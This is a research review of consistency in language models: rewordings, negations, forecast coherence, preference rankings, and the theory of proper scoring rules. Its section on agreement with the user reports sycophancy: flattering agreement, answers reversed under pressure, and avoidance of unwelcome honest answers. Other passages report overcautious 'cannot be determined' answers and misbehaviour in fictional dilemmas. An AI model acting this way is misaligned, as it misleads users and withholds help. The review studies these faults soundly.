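Language models usually give the same answer to a reworded factual question. They contradict themselves more often when a question contains several negations or when several answers have to fit together. Forecasts they make in separate conversations are often inconsistent with one another. Most published tests cover models released in 2025 or early 2026, although one study of leading questions includes models from autumn 2026.

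### Rewordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* tests 13 models, none newer than spring 2025, at temperature zero on four benchmarks. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, many of them obscure, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several rewordings of each question. The researchers discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. People inspected about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so some rewordings may still have changed the question.

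The table gives the mismatch rate for five of the models. This is the share of questions where the original answer and the majority answer across the wordings got different labels. On the factual benchmarks, the labels are right, wrong and not attempted.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 16.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
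| Qwen3-32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 17.5% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The highest rate was 23.3%, for Qwen3-0.6B on MATH-500. Qwen3-1.7B's rate on TruthfulQA was nearly as high, but its accuracy by majority answer was 16.9%, the same as on the original wordings, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Qwen2.5-7B's near-perfect consistency on SimpleQA means little, because it declined to answer 97% of the questions in a subset of the benchmark.

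Looking only at the majority answer also misses occasional failures. GPT-4.1's answers received at least two different labels across wordings of the same question for 29.7% of SimpleQA questions and 15.1% of GSM8K questions. Across six sizes of Qwen3, larger models were more consistent on average. Models that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering were also more consistent on average, although many of their answers still changed.

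*BiAxisBias* (2026) separates the effect of wording from that of random sampling. The researchers asked eight models whether they agreed with 40 statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question. Answers to two different wordings disagreed in 7.0% of cases, and answers to two identical prompts disagreed in 4.2%, so more than half of the disagreement would have appeared without rewording. The remaining difference is uncertain because the study covered only eight models, and one of the paper's confidence intervals for it includes zero.

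Models are much less consistent on borderline questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models could help judges decide what a word ordinarily means. Fifteen models judged 138 scenarios, each in nine versions of the question, and only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment every time. Some versions reversed the order of the answer choices or added a negation, which are larger changes than substituting a synonym. Using nine versions also makes at least one disagreement more likely, and a small change in wording can change a model's answer when it is almost undecided about a borderline case.

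### Leading questions and other languages

In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes-or-no questions by replacing a word with a synonym or an antonym, or by adding a weaker or stronger phrase that seeks agreement. Many models said yes more often when the question sought agreement, and models were particularly likely to answer inconsistently when a word was replaced with an antonym. Some of these tendencies were already present after pretraining, and later training did not fully remove them.

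*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested agreement-seeking phrases on 106 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The questions concern 20 personal decisions rather than facts, but they still allow a test of logic. For example, a user choosing between Luna and Willow as a cat's name asks in one conversation whether Luna is the better choice, and in another whether Willow is. Answering no to both is consistent if the model rates the names equally, but answering yes to both is contradictory.

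When the prompt named both options, GPT-3.5-Turbo said yes to 56% of neutral questions and 85% of statements ending in "right?". At that rate, it must have agreed with both options in at least 70% of pairs (2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7). GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, agreed 19 percentage points less often when the user added "right?". When the prompt named only one option, the effect of adding "right?" ranged from +7 points for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

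A negative effect also means that the wording changed the answers, and the newer models are still influenced by what the user wants to hear. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points when the prompt named one option. Part of that increase may be legitimate, because a model can take "maybe?" as asking whether Luna might be the better choice, and the answer could be yes for either name.

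The language of a prompt also affects the answer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test that asked models to pick any word. In English, "serendipity" made up 41% of the answers from 44 models. When researchers asked in 44 languages, the most common word was different in each. Any word is a correct answer, so these differences are not inconsistencies, but they show that a habit learned in one language need not carry over to another. Daniel Dragonevskiy compared probabilities for factual claims in Russian and English.

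### Logical relations

Gu and Chen tested five models in April 2026, two of them at two levels of reasoning, on their families of five questions. One base question states that it is raining and that if it is raining then the ground is wet, and asks whether the ground is wet. A second version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, which is equivalent: if the ground is not wet then it is not raining. A third asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The right answer to all three is yes. The other two versions are a negated question, whose answer is no, and one in the passive voice.

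The last three columns of the table give the share of families in which the model correctly answered both the base question and that column's version of it.

| Model | Base question | Whole family | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
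| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

The passive voice made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-mini, but the contrapositive caused errors in more than a quarter of families. High reasoning removed most of these errors. The best result came from o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model.

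GPT-5.4 got the same overall score with and without high reasoning because two large changes cancelled out. Some families stack two or three negations on a simple claim, such as that cats are mammals. With high reasoning, the share of these families that GPT-5.4 answered entirely correctly rose from 50% to 94%. For families about "all" and "some", the share fell from 92% to 20%, and the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. It gave this answer to about half of the base questions too, so part of the fall reflects excessive caution rather than contradiction.

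*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets of linked questions and 1,904 questions in all. In one kind of contradiction it tests for, a model affirms a conditional but denies its contrapositive. A model might agree that every licensed shop displays a certificate but deny that a shop without a certificate is unlicensed. The older GPT-4.1 did best of the 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

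Independent errors could account for the gap. A set contains about four questions on average. If a set passes only when every answer is right, a model that gets each question right independently with a probability of 83% will pass 0.83⁴, or about 47%, of sets of four. GPT-4.1's score could therefore reflect its error rate alone, with no additional tendency to contradict itself. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* reports a similar baseline set consistency of 0.56 on 390 bundles of questions, before any repair.

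Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LogiConBench*, test a different skill, which is whether a model can reason about consistency when all the statements are in one prompt. In their hardest task, the model must list every combination of true and false that a group of statements allows. Take three statements about a lamp: it is red, it is red and heavy, and it is red or heavy. There are eight ways to label them true or false, and only four are possible:

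| The lamp is red | Red and heavy | Red or heavy |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | True |
| False | False | True |
| False | False | False |

A model scores only if it lists exactly these four. GPT-5 did best of the 14 models, averaging 34% when given three worked examples with reasoning. It scored 51% on groups of three statements and 16% on groups of five. The second-best model, Grok 4 Fast, averaged 12%.

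GPT-5's lists overlapped heavily with the correct ones, and leaving out one possible combination is a failure of systematic search, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 contradicts itself two-thirds of the time. In the easiest *LogiConBench* task, which asks whether a given set of labels contains a contradiction, GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time. It can usually recognise a contradiction when the conflicting statements are in the same prompt.

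A model's consistency also depends on the settings around a question. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam put 120 pairs of related questions to four models under six configurations. These differed in the system prompt, which is a developer's standing instructions to the model, and in whether the model had to reason step by step. The models contradicted themselves about twice as often when the two questions in a pair had different configurations as when they had the same one.

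The pairs covered deduction, induction and abduction, which is inference to the best explanation. Abductive pairs were the most prone to contradictions. Such a pair might ask whether rain is the best explanation for a wet pavement, and then whether a passing street cleaner explains it better. Step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions in deductive pairs but increased them in abductive ones. A deduction has one right answer, but a model that reasons about the wet pavement twice can reach a different plausible cause each time.

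### Forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on their basic test of 14 events about a stock's next-day return. They used 100 combinations of stock and date from August to December 2025. Each prompt gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability of one event, without access to the other questions or answers.

The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's forecasts coherent would therefore typically mean moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B, the average correction was 0.2 points, although it was at least one point in 6 of the 100 cases. Three newer models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. The models' accuracy varied far less than their coherence.

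Andrews and Sarkar ran their other experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they had chosen partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. Its incoherence grew when questions linked two stocks. For example, the probability that stock A falls sharply must equal the sum of the probabilities that A falls sharply and stock B finishes in each of four ranges. Adding 16 such joint events to the questions about each stock alone raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's entire profit in the basic test. Questions that linked several days also raised the average profit.

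Part of this rise might come from asking more questions. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight events that differed only in how tightly the events were logically linked. Each set contained the four ranges for one stock and four joint events. In the tightly linked sets, the joint events together made up one of the ranges, and in the others they were spread across different ranges. The tightly linked sets gave a profit 0.001 higher for two stocks, and a similar comparison for two days gave a difference of 0.002. Both differences are small, but their confidence intervals exclude zero.

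Irrelevant remarks had larger effects, up to about ten times the basic profit. The researchers added one of seven remarks from the person requesting the forecast, and most of them increased incoherence significantly. In one, the person said their phone battery was at 70%, and in another, that they had drunk coffee that morning. The two largest increases came from a remark that the person felt optimistic and from a self-described amateur's guess that the probability was around 70%. A number like this can cause incoherence by pulling the forecasts for an event and its opposite towards the same value.

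A user's optimism could conceivably be evidence about a stock. Even real evidence should leave the forecasts coherent with one another, but it did not always do so. Profits rose when the prompt named the company, and rose much further when it added a news headline. They fell when the prompt listed how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose sharply when the model had to count those frequencies itself. Random sampling explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

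Incoherence also appears in forecasts of real events outside the stock market. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B on 30 groups of related questions built from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions. One question asks whether a coming Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which cannot be more likely than a score of at least 90%. When each question was asked in a separate chat, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Counting Dutch books does not measure the size of the violations, so the profits could have been small, like those of GPT-OSS-120B.

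Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, measured coherence in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. These are much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion, so the results may not carry over to leading models. The test used 600 groups of related claims, some about invented things and others about facts such as capitals and mountain heights. Dragonevskiy read the probability that the model gave to an affirmative answer at the first token, rather than asking the model for a number. Two of the prompt formats worked reliably, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

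| Model | Median profit within one format | Mean profit across the two formats | Claims with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

Within one format, the typical group of claims was close to coherent. Dragonevskiy had preregistered that a median below 0.05 for every model would count as negligible incoherence, and all four medians were below it. The comparison across formats came afterwards and was exploratory. Its profit is half the gap between a model's probabilities for the same claim in two formats, so the average gap was about 30 percentage points for the 1.5-billion model, 4 for the 3-billion model and 13 for the 7-billion model. A profit above 0.25 means the two probabilities were more than 50 points apart.

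The gap therefore did not shrink steadily with model size, although three models from one family are too few to establish a trend. The first two columns are not directly comparable, because a few large violations raise a mean but barely affect a median. The formats differed in both language and answer words, so the test does not show which difference caused the gap. The very low medians of the larger Qwen models partly reflect extreme confidence rather than well-judged probabilities.

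### Where inconsistency concentrates

Models make errors on negation even when their median profit across all the main relations is close to zero. In the English format, Qwen2.5-7B's median profit on pairs of a claim and its negation was 0.105, about a thousand times its median for all the main relations together. GPT-5.4-mini's errors on contrapositives and the weakness on antonyms that Takayama and colleagues found fit the same pattern. Knowledge of the subject does not prevent such failures, since without high reasoning GPT-5.4 made errors on half of the families that stacked negations on claims as simple as the one about cats.

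Contradictions are also more common on facts that a model has not learned well. Dragonevskiy broke down the results for negations and paraphrases by subject. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median profit was zero on capitals and on people's ages, but 0.43 on which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 on which of two rivers is longer. A bet on two claims can earn at most 0.5, which happens when a model assigns a probability of 1 to both a claim and its negation, so the model's typical answers about rivers were almost as contradictory as possible. *Flip It and Reverse It* (Smith, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, likewise found that models treat rare relations less coherently than common ones. Small open models became significantly more consistent only when a relation was likely or very likely, and treated plausible relations much like impossible ones.

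A similar pattern appears across models. On TruthfulQA, *Same Question, Different Answers* compares the share of questions a model gets right in every wording with the share it gets right in at least one. The difference is largest for models of moderate accuracy and smaller for the strongest ones. Models sometimes got a question wrong in its original wording but right in a reworded version, and counting these successes would raise a model's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

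## Do models express the same values and preferences across prompts?

In this research, a preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not any feeling lies behind it. Unlike factual questions, questions about preferences, such as whether to choose a new park or a faster train line, have no correct answers, so researchers can only compare a model's choices with one another.

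A change of role or audience can also justify a different answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told models to pretend to be afraid, and the models then almost never chose a gamble over a guaranteed sum. A frightened character might well refuse gambles, so these choices do not contradict those the same model makes without the instruction. Andrews therefore recommends testing consistency within one role.

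Even when a model is playing a role, irrelevant details in the prompt should not change its answers. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the profiles of 340 real survey respondents and asked how each person would answer two questions about vaccines. Every profile contained the same six facts. On the question about confidence in federal oversight, moving party affiliation from last place to first raised agreement with the respondents' real answers by 0.16 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. Claude's predictions were almost identical in ten repeated runs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain its shift.

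### Fitting one ranking to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices fit a single ranking. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, A or B. The researchers put the prompts to 23 models, usually ten times each, and showed every pair in both orders. They estimated how strongly a model preferred one outcome to another from the share of its answers that favoured that outcome.

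They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assigns each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The outcome with the higher utility on a given occasion wins, so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. Fitting means finding the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers started with a random selection and then added pairs that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

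Some patterns of choice do not fit any ranking. If a model always picks a kayak over a horse, the horse over a parrot and the parrot over the kayak, the kayak's mean utility would have to be higher than itself. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate of cycles was below 1% for the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Unlike a test based on Afriat's theorem, this method needs no prices or budgets.

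The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it seems. The list of outcomes includes both a kayak and an asteroid impact, so three drawn at random usually differ a great deal in appeal, and even a model with only rough preferences would seldom produce a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared utilities across prompts. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven languages, different framings, different option labels, and prompts with typing errors. The researchers also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but they still often chose another.

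### Always choosing option A

GPT-4o picked option A when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it must choose. Averaging the two orders counts this behaviour as a 50% preference, which improved the fit for a wide range of models. Their explanation is plausible, but a user who asks only once will still get an answer that depends on the order of the options.

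Tak and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a failure. They tested four axioms about choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose choices satisfy these axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function.

| Axiom | What it requires | How Tak and colleagues tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options | Swap the order of the options; the choice should stay the same |
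| Transitivity | Preferences contain no cycles | Ask about all three pairs among three options |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as a middle one | Offer a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and vary the odds; the choice should switch only once |
| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into both options leaves the preference unchanged | Compare $30 with $20, then a 67% chance of each, with $10 otherwise |

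Across several model families, models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. They satisfied them somewhat less often when told to act out an emotion. However, the prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so these two tests measure how reliably a model pursues a given goal rather than whether it has stable preferences of its own. Without a stated goal, even a simple choice could be ambiguous. Offered $20 or $30, one Qwen model reasoned that it could not receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose $30.

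Results also vary by axiom. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), between 95.7% and 100% of the tested triples were transitive, depending on the model. But the models violated another common requirement, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this requirement, for example, a model that prefers a bond to a share should still prefer the bond to the share when gold is added to the options.

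In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and had to answer it. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Excluding the six models with the strongest bias towards one position changed this only to −0.60, although the rank correlation was then no longer statistically significant. In an experiment with professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, so weak models that choose by position may account for much of the apparent trend in that experiment. Wang and colleagues still prefer the results for all models, because they consider a cycle incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting preferences.

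A model's ranking of outcomes does not necessarily guide its other behaviour. Wang and colleagues report that *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect.

### Changing the format of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They listed the possible answers in ascending or descending order, and asked for either an answer's number or its full text. These changes do not affect what the questions mean, but they often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

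In a second experiment, the models rated pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating changed the results a lot when the letters differed in long-term or short-term outlook, but barely when they differed in attitudes to hierarchy. Ratings also changed with the role the model played, such as hiring manager or career coach. Khan and colleagues argue that these roles should not lead to different views of a letter, but this is debatable, since a coach may look for different qualities than an employer.

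Khan and colleagues challenge Mazeika and colleagues most directly on the value of human lives. The earlier paper had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

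This does not show that the original pattern was random. If a model favours the same country in both orders, position bias cannot be the reason. But the size of the preference is hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries, one life in Japan is worth N lives in the United States when

ln N = (b_Japan − b_US) / a

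When the number of lives has little influence on the model's choices, even a slight preference between countries produces a large exchange rate. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their test does not show whether GPT-4o would give up ten lives for one if it could also answer "no preference".

The two papers mostly measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether a model's choices in one format fit a single ranking, while Khan and colleagues ask whether its answers stay the same across formats. If a model ranks three policies A, B, C in one format and C, B, A in another, its choices contain no cycles within either format, yet its choice between any two policies depends on the format. The papers disagree over whether a ranking obtained from forced choices reflects the model's own preferences or is an effect of the format. The strong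 correlations across rewordings suggest that it reflects the model's preferences, but those rewordings all kept the forced choice, which Khan and colleagues removed.

### Small improvements to an outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a stricter test from 100 of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, they produced three weaker and three stronger versions, and compared all seven with 30 other outcomes. If a model chooses "a vaccine protects half a village" over a kayak in 60% of trials, for example, it should choose a version in which the vaccine protects the whole village over the kayak in at least 60%. A series of seven versions passes if the share of wins never falls as the outcome improves.

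On average, 59.5% of series passed across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. So they could recognise an improvement, but did not reliably account for it when comparing the outcome with something else.

The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns give the share of series with a statistically significant trend.

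| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |

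Reasoning raised the pass rate for every model except GLM-4.5, but it made significant trends less common for all six. A flat series also passes, so a model can do well by ignoring the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate of all 16 configurations and the fewest significant trends. Reasoning may therefore raise the pass rate partly by making models less sensitive to the improvements. However, the test is strict about small dips, since one more loss in 20 trials is enough to fail a series.

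The larger GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-Mini with and without reasoning, which goes against the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three models from one family are weak evidence against a pattern across 23, but they show that a larger model is not always more coherent. The subject made a bigger difference. On average, models with reasoning passed 89% of series about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training texts contain more disagreement about freedom and religion, and that the models reproduce it.

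Models' choices also fit a single ranking of moral principles only some of the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral scenarios, which differed in severity and order of presentation. A model's choices fit one ranking in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set. GPT-5.2's choices did so most often, in 10 of 12 sets.

### Agreement with the user

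Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure of invariance, because the model's answer changes when only the user's stated preference has changed. Human feedback can encourage sycophancy by rewarding agreement.

Measuring sycophancy properly requires comparing a model's answers across prompts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how many correct answers become wrong after the user objects. It counts changes from wrong to right separately, since an objection can also help a model correct itself. The paper also measures how often a model agrees with the user's opinion. This rate reveals sycophancy only if the prompts include users on both sides of each question, because a model may already share a user's view.

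*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined models in use in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It counted the considerations each model offered for and against the option a user was leaning towards. On average, every model gave more in favour than against, and newer models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People may lean towards options that really have more in their favour, so this is not a pure test of invariance. Parikh's questions about choices such as a cat's name mostly avoid this problem, and nearly every model still agreed more often when the user had already settled on an option.

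A model may also judge a user's conduct differently when it is replying to that user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgements of moral conflicts and unpopular opinions with their replies to the people concerned. In their replies, seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, shifted towards agreement or taking no position. Shifts from disagreement to partial agreement were least common for GPT-4o and Claude, at 13.2% and 17.6%. A model can reasonably be more tactful in a reply than in a private assessment, but it can do this without changing its judgement.

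Other tests find almost no sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) checked whether four models would mirror an opinion, retract an answer under pressure or accept a false premise. The rate of sycophancy was zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. Each combination had only 30 responses, so the tests could have missed a true rate of nearly 10%. The paper concludes that the tests have become too easy for leading models.

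By contrast, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" led ten models to reverse 46% of their classifications on average. It notes that benchmarks usually fix the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether the user names an answer, although these choices can affect the result. A reversal rate of zero on one benchmark and a high rate on another may both be accurate for the prompts used.

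When Wang and colleagues let 20 models choose which question to answer, all of them avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Tests that score answers miss this preference, and a test of invariance would miss it too because the preference is consistent across prompts.

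### Does trained character carry over?

Developers also train models to show character traits, such as honesty or concern for others, and expect these traits to appear in situations that the training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested this by training older versions of Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then placing them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Misbehaviour on this different task fell almost to zero. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

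Training on examples that resembled the test improved the test score, but separate audits of the model's behaviour showed no improvement. A model can therefore score well because it is familiar with one kind of situation, much as it can learn to answer one wording of a question.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model misbehaved but did not compare its answers across matched prompts. A direct test of consistency would present the same dilemma once as a request for advice and once as the model's own decision, then check whether the model follows its own advice.

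## Why might training on separate examples produce consistent answers?

Pointwise training never compares a model's answers to different prompts, but it can still make those answers consistent. If the correct answers agree with one another, bringing the model's answer to every prompt closer to the correct one also brings its answers closer to agreeing. Two mathematical results make this precise, but real training only partly meets the conditions each requires.

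### Scoring rules that penalise incoherence

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability based on the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% gets a penalty of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes 60%. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), stating 60% leads to an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and stating 65% raises it to 0.2425. The unsquared difference is not proper, because the same exaggeration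 lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. The logarithmic penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper, and language models minimise it in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts and any continuous proper scoring rule, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No other set has a lower total penalty than a coherent set in every outcome. The total is a sum with one term per forecast, so a pointwise loss can penalise incoherence without comparing forecasts.

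Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance of more than 10 cm of snow tomorrow and a 55% chance of more than 5 cm. The first event implies the second, so it cannot be more likely. The table compares the total Brier score of these forecasts with that of two coherent alternatives.

| Snowfall | 95% and 55% (incoherent) | 75% and 75% | 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 cm | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
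| Between 5 and 10 cm | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.37 |
| Less than 5 cm | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.17 |

Both alternatives beat the incoherent forecasts whatever the weather does, but neither beats the other in every row.

For the Brier score, the proof is simple geometry. The two forecasts together are a point in a square. The three possible outcomes are the corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the point to the corner that comes true. Moving from a point outside the triangle to the nearest point in it, here from (0.95, 0.55) to (0.75, 0.75), shortens the distance to all three corners. Dragonevskiy adds that the penalty always falls by at least the squared length of the move, here 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure,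 the Bregman divergence, for which a similar inequality holds. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

The incentive to be coherent shrinks as violations get smaller. If the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 110%, lowering each by 5 points reduces the total Brier score by 0.005. If they add up to 102%, lowering each by 1 point reduces it by only 0.0002. The theorem also assumes that the loss covers every forecast in the set and scores them all against the same facts.

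The theorem applies to the probabilities that a model assigns to answers such as "yes" and "no", not directly to percentages that it writes out. Pretraining scores a written "70%" by how well the model predicted that text, not by whether the event happened. The argument therefore applies more directly to Dragonevskiy's measurements, which used token probabilities, than to the stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected.

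### How far apart can two answers be?

No trained model reaches the lowest possible loss, so it matters how much inconsistency a small shortfall allows. Let q(y | x) be the ideal distribution of answers y to a prompt x, meaning the one that the training answers come from, and let p(y | x) be the model's distribution. The average logarithmic loss on x has two parts:

−Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q/p)

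The first part is the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect model because the answers vary. The second is the excess loss, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL below). With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this distance by the excess loss:

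TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL/2)

Now take two prompts, x and x′, with the same ideal answers. The distance between the model's two answers is at most the sum of their distances from the ideal:

TV(pₓ, pₓ′) ≤ √(KLₓ/2) + √(KLₓ′/2)

Suppose the excess loss averages ε nats over the prompts in such pairs. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so if the two prompts have the same average excess loss, each term on the right averages at most √(ε/2), and their sum averages at most √(2ε). If the excess loss is spread unevenly between the two prompts, the limit is smaller, so √(2ε) is valid in either case.

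Test prompts may be rarer in training than in testing. If no prompt is more than C times likelier in testing than in training, the average excess loss in testing is at most Cε, and the bound becomes

average TV ≤ √(2Cε)

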